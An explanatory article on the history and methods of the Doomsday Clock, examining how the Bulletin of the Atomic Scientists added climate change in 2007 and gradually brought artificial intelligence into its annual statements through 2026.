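# How the Doomsday Clock Came to Count Climate Change and Artificial Intelligence

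## What the Doomsday Clock measures and how its time is set

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself with technologies it has made. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher in Chicago, has kept it since 1947. Midnight represents a human-made catastrophe that ends civilization as we know it, and the Bulletin moves the hands toward or away from midnight when it judges that the danger has grown or shrunk. On January 27, 2026, it set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before.

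For most of the Clock's history, the danger it represented was nuclear war. In January 2007 the Bulletin counted climate change alongside nuclear weapons for the first time, and its later statements added "disruptive technologies", including artificial intelligence. Whether a danger belongs on the Clock depends partly on what the Clock measures, and the people who set it make more modest claims about it than the headlines each January suggest.

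### A cover illustration

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, started the Bulletin within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The first issues were mimeographed collections of articles, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The editors wanted a proper cover for the June 1947 issue, the first in magazine form, and asked Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter whose husband had worked on the bomb. In *Doomsday Clockwork* (reprinted by Transcend Media Service, 2015), Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, writes that Langsdorf first thought of using the symbol for uranium. After listening to the scientists argue about what they had made, she drew a clock to suggest that little time remained to get the weapons under control. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight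 because "it looked good to my eye."

So no estimate of danger lay behind the first setting, and every later setting is a move away from that one.

Midnight originally meant an exchange of nuclear weapons, but its meaning has since widened. Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chairs the board that sets the Clock, defined it as the end of civilization in a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk of human extinction from AI. Some people may survive midnight in Holz's sense, but electricity, phones and functioning governments would be gone. This definition fits nuclear war, which has a before and an after, better than it fits a warming climate. Rachel Bronson, Benedict's successor, conceded in remarks quoted by the University of Chicago that it is much harder to say when midnight has struck for climate. In response to that difficulty, she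 pointed to climate tipping points, which people may pass years before they feel the effects and from which recovery would be very difficult, if it is possible at all.

### Who sets the time

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, decided where to set the clock for a quarter of a century, until his death in 1973. He was a scientist, a Russian speaker and a leader of the international disarmament movement. He talked with experts inside and outside many governments, moved the hand when he thought the situation called for it, and explained his reasons in the magazine. He first moved it in 1949, from seven minutes before midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

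The Bulletin's accounts differ on who set the time after Rabinowitch's death. Benedict wrote in 2015 that the Science and Security Board, the panel of experts that sets the Clock today, took over in 1973, and Bronson gave the same date in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. But no board of that name seems to have existed then. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, the panel's own page, dates it to a 2008 vote that split the old Board of Directors into the Science and Security Board and a Governing Board. Older Bulletin wording, preserved in The Nuclear World's *The Doomsday Clock*, also says that the Board of Directors decided when to move the hand. Benedict and Bronson were probably using the later name for the earlier board. The Board of Directors would then have set the time from Rabinowitch's death until 2008. This board added climate change in January 2007,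 and the Science and Security Board first moved the hands in January 2010.

Board members now track figures throughout the year, such as the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the rate at which the sea is rising. They also look at whether governments are keeping their agreements. The board meets twice a year, in June and November according to CNN (2018). Members do what Holz calls "deep dives" into particular subjects and talk to many people outside the board. They then discuss whether things have got better or worse over the past year, counting all the ways in which civilization could end, until they reach a consensus. They also consult the Board of Sponsors, a larger group of eminent scientists that included 16 Nobel laureates in 2015 and includes eight now. The Bulletin announces the result in late January.

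The Science and Security Board has 18 members. Judging by the biographies that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in April 2024, five of them worked mainly on nuclear weapons and international security, five on climate and energy, and three on biology and public health. Herb Lin of Stanford studied cyber policy, and Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general, wrote about technology in war. None of the biographies named AI as a field, so the people weighing AI against the older dangers knew much more about the older dangers. The membership may have changed since, and a board that consults widely can get advice its own members lack.

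Holz described the procedure to Shapira as "informed discussion and consensus", with "no math involved". He would like that to change, and has been working on what he calls a "doomsday equation". To use it, the board would write down each danger, a starting probability for each, and the ways in which one danger makes another more likely. The starting probabilities would have to come from judgment, because humanity has had "one run at it" and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to take frequencies. Holz has found that the links between dangers matter most. The numbers sound reasonable when he treats each danger separately, but even a mild link between dangers changes the total radically. For now the equation is one physicist's project, and the board does not use it to set the Clock.

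### What a second is worth

The size of a move is hard to interpret because no equation sets the Clock. In January 2007, the Bulletin moved it from seven minutes to midnight to five, removing 120 seconds, or 29% of the time remaining. The board moved it from 90 seconds to 89 in 2025, a 1% cut, and from 89 to 85 in 2026, a 4.5% cut. The 2007 move was 120 times as large as the 2025 move in seconds and about 26 times as large as a share of the time remaining, but neither ratio measures how much more dangerous the world had become.

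The Clock's times can't be converted into probabilities without inventing a rule. The Bulletin supplies none, and the scale doesn't imply one, because Langsdorf chose the original seven minutes for how it looked on the page. One invented rule could treat 17 minutes, the farthest the Clock has ever stood from midnight, as no risk and midnight as certainty, with risk rising in a straight line between them. Under that rule, the 2007 move raised the risk from 59% to 71%, and 85 seconds means 92%. Another could set the risk at 40% for 85 seconds and double it whenever the remaining time halves. Seven minutes then means 8%, and the risk reaches 100% at 34 seconds, before the Clock reaches midnight.

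A probability also needs a period, since a 40% chance of catastrophe this year is very different from a 40% chance this century. The Clock does not specify one. When Shapira asked for a probability of doom, Holz first had to settle on an outcome (the end of civilization) and a period (about a century), and then gave a range instead of a number. Holz would be shocked by anything under 20%, did not believe 99%, and put the peak at 30 or 40%, perhaps as high as 50%. Holz distinguished this personal view from the board's, and it cannot be derived from "85 seconds". Benedict said in 2015 that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool".

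A move of the clock does show a direction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained the one-second move of 2025 in these terms: *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* says the world was already so close to the precipice that even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. If so, it is not clear what four seconds add. *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, asks what a change of 4 seconds could mean on a base of 89 and admits to having no idea. Holz's account of the procedure doesn't settle it either. Asking whether things got better or worse tells the board which way to move the clock, but it must determine how far in some other way.

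The Clock's setters have been running out of room to move it closer to midnight. When it stood at three minutes, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* wondered whether they would have to start moving it in seconds. They did so in 2020, and that same month Tom Vaughan, in The Globe Post, called the minutes and seconds essentially arbitrary and took the shrinking steps as a sign that the setters had no space left. If so, a second in 2026 does not represent the same amount of change as a second in 2007, and a small recent move need not mean a small change in the world.

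### Objections to the method

James Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had reviewed it. Alex Barasch had complained in *Slate* in 2018 that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists neither explained its method nor tried to quantify it. They are largely right on the facts. The Bulletin publishes its reasons at length every year, but *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) covers wars, warheads, temperatures, pathogens and AI without assigning a weight to any of them.

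Benedict defended the Bulletin's approach by comparing it to that of a doctor, who reaches a diagnosis by weighing test results along with things that are harder to measure. This is a decent answer to the charge that a judgment without a formula is worthless, since much expert work has no formula. But the comparison only explains how the board works and gives no reason to think it is accurate. A doctor has seen other patients and finds out in time which diagnoses were wrong. The people who set the Clock have only one case, and if they underestimate the danger badly enough, nobody will be around to correct them.

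Ball also objected that the Clock has never been set earlier than 17 minutes to midnight, which to Ball resembles a risk scale of 1 to 100 with no reading under 99, and argued that an alarm that never switches off stops being an alarm. The comparison with a scale assumes that its far end means safety, and the Clock has no far end. The objection to permanent alarm is stronger. Benedict wrote in 2015 that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as toward it, although the tally was already 13 moves forward and 8 back. All six moves since then have been forward. That may be because the world has become steadily more dangerous, but people learn less each year from a warning that only becomes more severe. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, Bronson defended the Clock as a simple, blunt message that connects with people whom science puts off. That is a reasonable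 defence of the Clock as a warning, but it doesn't address whether the Clock works as a measurement.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the most specific charge, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but at five in 2007, which Pinker calls a far calmer year. The post on Lawyers, Guns and Money mistakenly says the Clock came closest to midnight during the missile crisis. The Bulletin did not move it then, though Harrison Brown, one of its editors, wrote on a flight to Washington that "Midnight is upon us", according to a *Guardian* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*.

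In the answers that Transcend Media Service reprinted, Benedict gave a practical explanation. The crisis was over within days, and too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Rabinowitch argued from principle that the Clock was meant to reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger in which mankind lives", not the ups and downs of the power struggle. On this view, a crisis should move the hand only if it leaves the world different. The Cuban crisis changed the world for the better, as Washington and Moscow then installed a direct line and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1963 the Bulletin moved the Clock back to twelve minutes to midnight.

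That explains the setting in October 1962 but not the one in 2007. If the Clock tracks the standing level of danger, then seven minutes to midnight in 1962 and five in 2007 imply that the standing danger was greater in 2007. Perhaps it was, since more countries had nuclear weapons and the Clock now took climate change into account. But the way the Bulletin sets the time gives little support for that claim. Rabinowitch chose seven minutes in 1960. Fifteen moves later, different people arrived at five, mostly by asking how things had changed since the last setting. Small misjudgments add up over that many moves, so two neighbouring settings can be compared fairly well, but two settings 45 years apart can hardly be compared at all. The same doubt applies to the announcement that 2026 is the most dangerous moment in the Clock's history.

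The present setters also do not keep strictly to Rabinowitch's rule. They moved the Clock in 2023 largely because of the war in Ukraine, which they argued was a lasting change because it was eroding the norms that restrain states. The 2026 statement mixes lasting changes with brief crises. It cites the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which is the kind of basic change Rabinowitch had in mind. But it also cites the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which ended within days, much like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight. The board moved the Clock four seconds for all of these developments together.

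## How climate change was added in 2007

The Bulletin had published articles on the climate for decades before its directors took the subject into account in setting the Clock. By the early 1960s contributors were warning that people were changing the atmosphere. In February 1978 the magazine ran a ten-page cover story, *Is Mankind Warming the Earth?*, by William Kellogg, a meteorologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Kellogg wrote that the build-up of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels suggested that mankind was warming the Earth, and that the consequences "could be enormous". Drollette (2014), revisiting the story for the Bulletin, found that Kellogg had wrongly expected temperatures to climb in a straight line but had rightly predicted that the polar regions would warm fastest. Kellogg also argued that no nation or small group of nations could deal with the problem alone,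 because both the burning of fossil fuels and the resulting warming were global, and the Bulletin's directors made much the same argument in 2007.

The story did not change the Clock's setting, though the people who set it did look beyond weapons. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (AFP, 2007) lists aid to poor nations among the reasons for the 1960 setting, shrinking development funds for 1968 and the repression of human rights for 1981. In 1980, when the Clock went from nine minutes to midnight to seven, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited "crises of resources" and a drift toward disaster "in almost all realms of social activity". That last phrase could cover almost any problem, but poverty and repression probably counted because they made countries more likely to fight, and midnight still meant nuclear war. When the board met for the Bulletin's 50th anniversary, The University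 of Chicago Magazine (1996) described the board's task as judging how close the world stood to "the midnight of nuclear disaster".

### The decision

On January 17, 2007, the board of directors moved the Clock from seven to five minutes to midnight and announced the change at a joint news conference in Washington and London. Beforehand, the directors and affiliated scientists discussed what doomsday meant and what could cause it, according to the BBC report *Climate resets 'Doomsday Clock'* (Bentley, 2007). They also consulted the Board of Sponsors, which then included 18 Nobel laureates. Benedict told the BBC that when they asked which technologies besides nuclear weapons could do such damage, "we quickly came to carbon-emitting technologies".

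In *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*, Brumfiel (2007) reported for Nature News that the group had considered nanotechnology and bioterrorism as well as climate change. In the published statement, *5 minutes to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2007), the directors judged only the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons.

The directors' decision about the other dangers is less clear. Their statement contains no argument for counting biology or nanotechnology. Yet Martin Rees, the president of the Royal Society and one of the sponsors, said in the announcement that both climate change and emerging technologies in the life sciences had "the potential to end civilization as we know it". According to the Bulletin's current timeline, the board chose in 2007 to count the life sciences and "other emerging technologies" along with climate change. *hmmm*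 (2007), a blog post from the day of the announcement, copies what appears to be the Bulletin's web page on the Clock, which lists nanotechnology too, but not AI. So the directors seem to have decided to count a whole class of dangers, though they made a public case only for climate change.

In December 2023, Rachel Bronson wrote in Peace Policy that the Clock could be measuring either how close humanity is to nuclear annihilation or how close it is to destroying itself with any technology of its own making. Nobody had to choose between these meanings in 1947, when only nuclear weapons could destroy humanity. By 2007 the directors thought a second technology could, and they chose the wider meaning.

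### The argument in the statement

The directors began with the best-supported part of their statement, the evidence that humans were causing the warming. They quoted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which had attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities. They added that the air held more carbon dioxide than at any time in 650,000 years. They also cited similar conclusions from three leading American scientific bodies, including the National Academy of Sciences.

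They warned that insects would carry diseases into places with no resistance to them, floods and spreading deserts would ruin farmland, storms and fires would get worse, and the sea would push people out of coastal cities. Over "the next three to four decades", or by 2037 to 2047, climate change could do "drastic harm" to the habitats that societies depend on. The press announcement used a stronger phrase, "irremediable harm". The difference matters because midnight on the clock represents the end of civilization, and societies can recover from drastic harm.

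Climate change could also make the nuclear danger worse. The directors expected it to contribute to mass migration and perhaps to wars over land and water. They also worried that countries were turning to nuclear power to cut emissions, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can easily be modified to enrich it for bombs. A bomb needs only 5 to 10 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In these arguments, climate change is what the Bulletin would later call a threat multiplier, something that makes other dangers more likely or harder to deal with, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe alone.

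The notice the Bulletin put out before the news conference, as quoted in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Doomsday clock reset for an alarming world*, mentioned climate change only as a source of pressure for more nuclear power, which could help weapons spread. The full statement made the much larger claim that climate change was a danger to civilization in its own right, which a reader could reject while still accepting the claim in the notice.

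Finally, the directors argued that a global problem needs global action, and they singled out the United States, then the largest emitter. They used a 2006 report by the economist Nicholas Stern to compare the cost of limiting climate change, about 1% of world output a year, with losses "as high as 5 percent" from leaving it alone. This understated Stern's estimate of the losses, which was at least 5%, and 20% or more when a wider range of damage was included.

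The directors did not explain how they got from these points to "nearly as dire". They said that 50 nuclear weapons could kill 200 million people, but they gave no death toll for climate change, only numbers of displaced people and a loss of income. A world that is 5% or even 20% poorer still has electricity and functioning governments. Their comparison therefore depended heavily on an incorrect passage, the only one that described destruction on a nuclear scale.

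### Eighty feet of water

The directors wrote that if nobody did anything more to cut emissions, the world would warm by 2.8°C (5°F) by 2100 and the sea would rise "about 80 feet". They said this would flood Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Washington and Miami, and displace 250 million people in China and 150 million in India.

Eighty feet is about 24 metres. When the directors wrote their statement, the IPCC's latest projection, in its 2001 *Working Group I* report, was a sea-level rise of 0.09 to 0.88 metres between 1990 and 2100. IPCC (2007), published a few weeks after the statement, projected a rise of 0.21 to 0.48 metres by the 2090s for the scenario with a best estimate of 2.8°C of warming. The top of the range for its worst scenario was 0.59 metres. The directors' figure is about 50 times 0.48 metres, the top of the range for the warming they assumed.

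The IPCC's scientists could not yet model how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, and they warned that values larger than their ranges "cannot be excluded". GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* repeats this caveat. Some researchers thought the published figures were far too low. James Hansen of NASA, among the most alarmed of them, wrote in *Climate catastrophe* (2007) that business as usual would almost certainly bring a rise "measured in metres within a century". But even a rise of five metres would be only about a fifth of what the directors described.

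The 80 feet probably also came from Hansen. In *The Threat to the Planet* (2006), an essay for the New York Review of Books, Hansen noted that the Earth was last five degrees warmer three million years ago, when the sea was about 80 feet higher. The essay lists the same five American cities in the same order. The comparison describes the sea level after ice sheets have fully adjusted to a warmer climate, which takes far longer than the warming itself. The directors appear to have assigned this eventual level to 2100.

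The mistake weakens the claim that climate change was nearly as dire as nuclear weapons within a few decades. The numbers of displaced people also depended on the 80-foot figure, and nobody had estimated the total harm from the other serious effects. The case for counting climate change still holds. Warming that commits later generations to losing their coastal cities is a grave danger even if the water takes centuries to arrive, and the arguments about farmland, disease and war don't depend on the figure.

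### How much climate moved the hand

The directors still put nuclear weapons first. They called climate change a threat "second only to nuclear weapons" and closed by asking leaders and the public to put nuclear dangers at the top of their agendas. They suggested ways to cut emissions, such as efficiency standards and gasoline taxes. But the ten specific steps they listed toward a safer world all concern nuclear weapons, materials or energy, and only the one about expanding nuclear power mentions climate change. Mark Strauss, the Bulletin's editor, said that nuclear war remained the primary concern, according to the Associated Press' *Nuclear environmental fears move doomsday clock* (2007).

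The Bulletin never said how much of the two-minute move was due to climate change and how much to nuclear weapons. Brumfiel's report gives the spread of nuclear technology as the chief reason, and nuclear news alone could easily account for the move. North Korea had tested a bomb in October 2006, diplomats had failed to halt Iran's programme, and the previous move, in 2002, had also been two minutes, even though climate change played no part in it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association was not surprised by the new setting and called 2006 one of the worst years for efforts to stop the spread of the bomb. The Bulletin's timeline entry for 2007 mentions only North Korea, Iran and the American and Russian arsenals.

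North Korea's nuclear test took place after the Clock was set in 2002, but carbon dioxide had been accumulating all along, including in 1991, when the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight. Whatever share of the 2007 move was due to climate change was therefore partly a correction to earlier settings, which had left it out and were never revised.

### The objections

Bronson acknowledged in 2023 that including climate change "remains one of the most controversial decisions" the Bulletin has made, and that it confuses some people. Much of the confusion is about time, because a nuclear exchange could destroy civilization in minutes while climate change takes decades. Will Boisvert, an essayist at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological answers to environmental problems, made this complaint in *Fear and Time*, written when the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight.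 Boisvert argued that counting minutes to midnight suits a nuclear holocaust but is meaningless for changes that unfold over decades and centuries, and that climate change will not bring a single day that leaves survivors with only ruins.

This is a good objection to the image of a clock. It is weaker against the judgment behind the image, because the minutes have never stood for a length of time, even for nuclear war, and because slow damage can become unavoidable long before it is complete. Bronson replied that climate change comes in gradations that nuclear war lacks, and that rising seas are already wiping out small societies at sea level, such as those on six of the Solomon Islands. That is true, and terrible for the people who live there, but it doesn't answer Boisvert. The Clock has a single midnight, for civilization as a whole, and the loss of six islands shows that the harm is real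 but not that it leads to the end of civilization.

The scale of the harm is a harder problem for the Bulletin. In *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017), Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, granted that climate change could cause disasters and aggravate conflicts but doubted that it heralded "the end of mankind". That standard is too strict, since midnight need not mean extinction, but it is difficult to say what lesser harm should qualify. According to an article excerpted in the forum post *Unwind the Doomsday Clock?* (2023), the climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert has suggested warming that leaves the world uninhabitable for about half of humanity. The article adds that the world is not on track for anywhere near that much warming, though some risk remains as long as there are fossil fuels left to burn. By that standard, climate change belongs on the Clock as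 an unlikely catastrophe, and the Bulletin's phrase "nearly as dire" is hard to defend.

Michael Oppenheimer, a geoscientist at Princeton, told the BBC in 2007 that whether climate change was as great a threat as nuclear war was "beside the point". He said the important thing was that an organization with 60 years' experience of the nuclear threat thought climate change deserved the same attention. This is a good defence of speaking out about the climate, but the directors had combined the two dangers in one clock setting, which requires some view of their relative size.

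Critics also thought the Clock had lost its nuclear message, and the coverage in 2007 supports them. A blog post at the libertarian magazine Reason, *"Repent, George W!" Said the Ticktockman*, said the hand was moving because of climate change, not a greater nuclear threat, which is nearly the opposite of what the directors wrote. In *Stopping the clock* (2012), the columnist Juliette Kayyem complained that the scientists had lost their "laser focus" on nuclear war by adding global warming and biological dangers, and called the result "diluting the brand". Rühle called the message "increasingly muddled". Other critics in 2007 objected to the Clock itself. In the Washington Times' *Doomsday, Anyone?* (2007), Ernest Lefever argued that even another use of nuclear weapons would not end civilization, which is a reason to scrap the Clock rather than to keep climate change off it.

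Bronson argues that a single measurement lets people ask whether humanity is at greater risk today than at earlier moments in its history. She is right that nobody could now answer this question by looking at nuclear weapons alone. But the widened Clock can't compare risk before and after 2007, because the earlier settings left out climate change. Bronson also pointed out that nuclear weapons and climate change both demand cooperation between countries, but so do many problems that don't threaten civilization, such as overfishing.

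### Moving back in 2010

In January 2010 the Science and Security Board moved the Clock back from five to six minutes to midnight. It gave two reasons in a statement reprinted in Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010). The nuclear powers were cooperating to reduce their arsenals and secure bomb-making material. And at the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen the month before, industrialized and developing countries had both pledged to limit their emissions, with the aim of keeping warming to 2°C.

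So climate news could help move the hand away from midnight as well as toward it, although the board again did not say how much of the minute was due to climate. The board was rewarding pledges to emit less carbon dioxide, which remove none of what is already in the air, whereas dismantling warheads immediately reduces their number. In Scientific American's *Making Good Time*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider called the moment an opportunity that would "not happen automatically". Rühle later accused the board of moving the Clock back "by several minutes" merely because it expected great things of President Obama. The Clock moved only one minute and the board cited actual negotiations, but much of the good news did consist of government promises.

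In January 2012 the board moved the Clock one minute closer to midnight, returning it to five minutes. In a statement quoted in University of Chicago News' *Doomsday clock moves one minute closer midnight*, the board explained that leaders had in many cases failed to continue the progress of 2010 or had reversed it.

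## How artificial intelligence entered the Clock's statements

The 2007 decision covered "other emerging technologies" as well as climate change, so the Science and Security Board never had to announce that the Clock would count AI. At first the board seems to have made little use of the phrase. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' summaries of the 2010, 2012 and 2015 settings cover nuclear weapons, climate change and, in 2012, the safety of reactors. These summaries are only a few sentences long, so the full statements may have mentioned AI in passing.

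### From "emerging" to "disruptive"

By January 2017, AI had a small place in the annual statement. In the preface to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), Rachel Bronson wrote that future innovation in "biology, artificial intelligence, and the cyber realm" might pose challenges similar to those of nuclear weapons and climate change. The board was watching these problems, which were "not yet fully realized".

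The board's own section on "emerging technologies" dealt mostly with hacking and Russian interference in the 2016 American election. It referred to "autonomous machine systems" rather than AI, giving as examples self-driving cars and weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision. The board thought these threats "could emerge in coming decades as existential" without good regulation, meaning dangerous to all of humanity or to modern civilization. The Clock's definition of midnight is similar.

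A year later, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the board kept "emerging technologies" in the heading but included autonomous weapons among the things that "already pose potential global security risks". Because the phrase uses both "already" and "potential", it is hard to tell how much the board thought had changed.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *annual report 2017* includes "disruptive technologies" in its description of the organization's mission, and in January 2019 the term replaced "emerging technologies" in the heading of the Clock statement. That statement, *A new abnormal* (2019), has a paragraph on AI in its section on "information warfare and other disruptive technologies". The board wrote that AI was advancing at a "rapid and largely unmanaged pace", and again worried most about autonomous weapons. It asked the international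 community to develop a "cooperative system" to bring out AI's benefits and limit its harm, but did not say what the system would do or who should run it. None of the statement's six recommendations mentions AI.

A technology can be both emerging and disruptive without being able to end civilization. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that its three areas of concern (nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies) are linked by the belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". Many things meet this criterion, since it concerns only where a danger comes from. Under the disruptive technologies heading, the board has discussed gene editing (2019), hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons (2020), and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter (2024). Biology was part of the section in 2019 and 2020 but had its own section by 2025.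 The board's discussion of AI under this heading therefore shows that it is concerned about AI, but not that it thinks AI could bring about midnight.

### Two dangers and a threat multiplier

In its January 2020 statement, the board ranked the dangers. It named nuclear war and climate change as "two simultaneous existential dangers" and described cyber-enabled information warfare as a "threat multiplier" that weakens society's ability to respond to them. Herb Lin, the board's specialist in cyber policy, had argued in the Bulletin in 2019 that information warfare was itself an existential threat, but the board as a whole took a more cautious view.

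The board did not count AI as one of the two dangers or as the multiplier. It discussed deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings, as part of information warfare, but did not connect them to AI. Its paragraph on AI was about the armed forces. The board repeated its concern about autonomous weapons and added that militaries were now using AI in command and control systems that outsiders could hack or manipulate. It therefore considered it "crucial" that humans keep control of nuclear command. This request was much more definite than the one in 2019. It was also timely, because the Bulletin had recently reported on two American experts who wanted AI in the nuclear command system. Yet the board left AI out of its list of subjects for talks between Washington and Moscow, which included cyber warfare, missile defence, space and hypersonic weapons.

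The board also wrote that "increasingly AI-assisted" militaries, together with more sophisticated weapons and more aggressive doctrines, could cause a global catastrophe. In this account, AI is itself a threat multiplier for war, although the board did not call it one.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before the Clock next moved, but the announcement of that move barely reflects the release. The headline of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) lists "Disruptive Technology" last among the dangers and doesn't name AI. The Bulletin attributes the move "largely but not exclusively" to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also cites, among other influences, the breakdown of the norms and institutions needed to limit the risks of "advancing technologies".

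By January 2024, AI came first in the title of the board's technology section, "AI and other disruptive technologies to watch". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024) described the advance of generative AI as the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It reported that some respected experts feared existential risks from further rapid progress, but called this point "highly contested" because other experts thought such risks speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing.

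The board itself then argued that AI can pose a physical threat only through a link to devices that change the physical world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would threaten humanity's existence, it said, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". The board accepted, however, that bad human decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems could pose existential threats.

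The argument is weaker than it looks. The warheads exist with or without a chatbot, so the extra danger in the board's example comes from connecting the two, which involves the AI as much as the warheads. People can also do damage by acting on an AI system's instructions or believing its falsehoods, even if the system controls no device. The board assumes this in its next paragraph, where it warns that AI-enabled corruption of information might keep the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

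The board was hopeful about regulation. It welcomed the European Union's proposed rules, an executive order by President Biden, a declaration that 28 countries had endorsed at Bletchley in England, and a declaration on military AI with 51 signatories. It wanted governments to agree first on which areas needed common rules for AI, such as the military and biotechnology, and then on the rules.

The 2025 announcement again connected AI with biology. The summary in *Closer than ever* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) lists "the combination of AI with biological research" among the biological threats. *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) quotes Suzet McKinney, a public health specialist on the board, warning of people "nefariously using AI" in such research. In 2020 the board had wanted people to keep control of nuclear command. Lin now went further and asked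 how far AI should support the decision "even if a human" always makes it. The statement called on leaders in general terms to reduce the threats from nuclear weapons, climate change and the potential misuse of biology and "a variety of emerging technologies".

### The statement of January 2026

AI is more prominent in the 2026 statement than in any of these. In the opening paragraph, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" alongside nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "other apocalyptic dangers". AI is the only one it describes as "potential". Two of the four proposals at the end of the statement concern AI. The board wants countries to cooperate on reducing the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats. It also wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their militaries,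 particularly in nuclear command and control.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the details in a separate section, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), which opens with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Organizations are using these models in critical processes despite doubts about their accuracy and their tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. The board regards military logistics and planning as relatively benign uses of AI and worries more about decisions to fire weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support it. The board answered that depending too heavily on "black-box systems", whose workings nobody can inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human in charge. This is the most specific of the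 board's fears about AI, and it fits the Clock well because it describes a way a nuclear war might start.

The board is less consistent about pathogens. The detailed section says only that "some researchers are concerned" about AI-designed pathogens, but the main statement, which surely has more readers, presents the design of pathogens "to which humans have no effective defenses" as a threat that the rapid development of AI already poses.

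The board no longer expresses hope about regulation. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, a move the board calls "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". The EU's AI Act was beginning to have effects, but the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken parts of it.

The passage on information reuses a sentence from 2024, which said it was "abundantly clear" that AI could "vastly accelerate" the corruption of information, but drops the words "abundantly" and "vastly". The board has become more certain of the consequences. In 2024 it wrote that this corruption "may be" an important factor in keeping the world from dealing with other threats, and in 2026 that it "will likely remain" an important obstacle. As an example, the board cites President Trump, who had shared AI-generated videos promoting a "medbed",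 an imaginary medical device from a conspiracy theory.

The last paragraphs of the section move from AI to cuts in American research, conflict in space and Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. Golden Dome could set off an arms race whether or not it uses AI, and it is in the section because the heading is broad enough to include it.

Neither the main statement nor the detailed section mentions misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or the possibility that people could lose control of such a system. "The potential threat of artificial intelligence" could cover both, but the threats the board goes on to describe come from people who use AI to do harm or rely on it too much. The 2024 section reported that experts disagreed about existential risk. In 2026 the board mentions only a "significant public debate" about AI's risks, and attributes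 the debate to the growing sophistication and use of language models and to doubts about their accuracy. The board doesn't explain why its account of the debate narrowed. Whether it should have included misalignment depends on how likely misalignment is to lead to catastrophe, which experts still dispute.

### Whether AI moved the hands

News coverage can give the impression that AI helped push the Clock forward. The Irish Times' *Doomsday Clock moves closer than ever to midnight* (2026) included "AI worries" among the factors behind the setting, which is a fair reading of the Bulletin's publicity. In the 2025 press release, Dombovari put "disruptive technologies like artificial intelligence" last of four factors, after the climate crisis. The 2026 release, in the copy that an Indian disarmament group posted, lists "major factors" with AI second and climate change last (Bulletin of the Atomic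 Scientists, 2026). The order may mean nothing, but placing AI ahead of climate change would have been surprising in 2007.

The board's own explanations are different.

| Year | Change | Main reason the board gave | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None (2 minutes) | Nuclear and climate threats, made worse by information warfare | One paragraph in the technology section |
| 2020 | 20 seconds closer | Leaders were dismantling the means of managing the dangers | One paragraph, mainly on military uses |
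| 2023 | 10 seconds closer | Largely the war in Ukraine | Not named in the headline or the stated reason |
| 2024 | None (90 seconds) | Continuing "unprecedented" danger | First in the technology section |
| 2025 | 1 second closer | Leaders had failed to change course | One of four factors in the press release |
| 2026 | 4 seconds closer | "Failure of leadership" | Listed in the opening paragraph and in two of four proposals |

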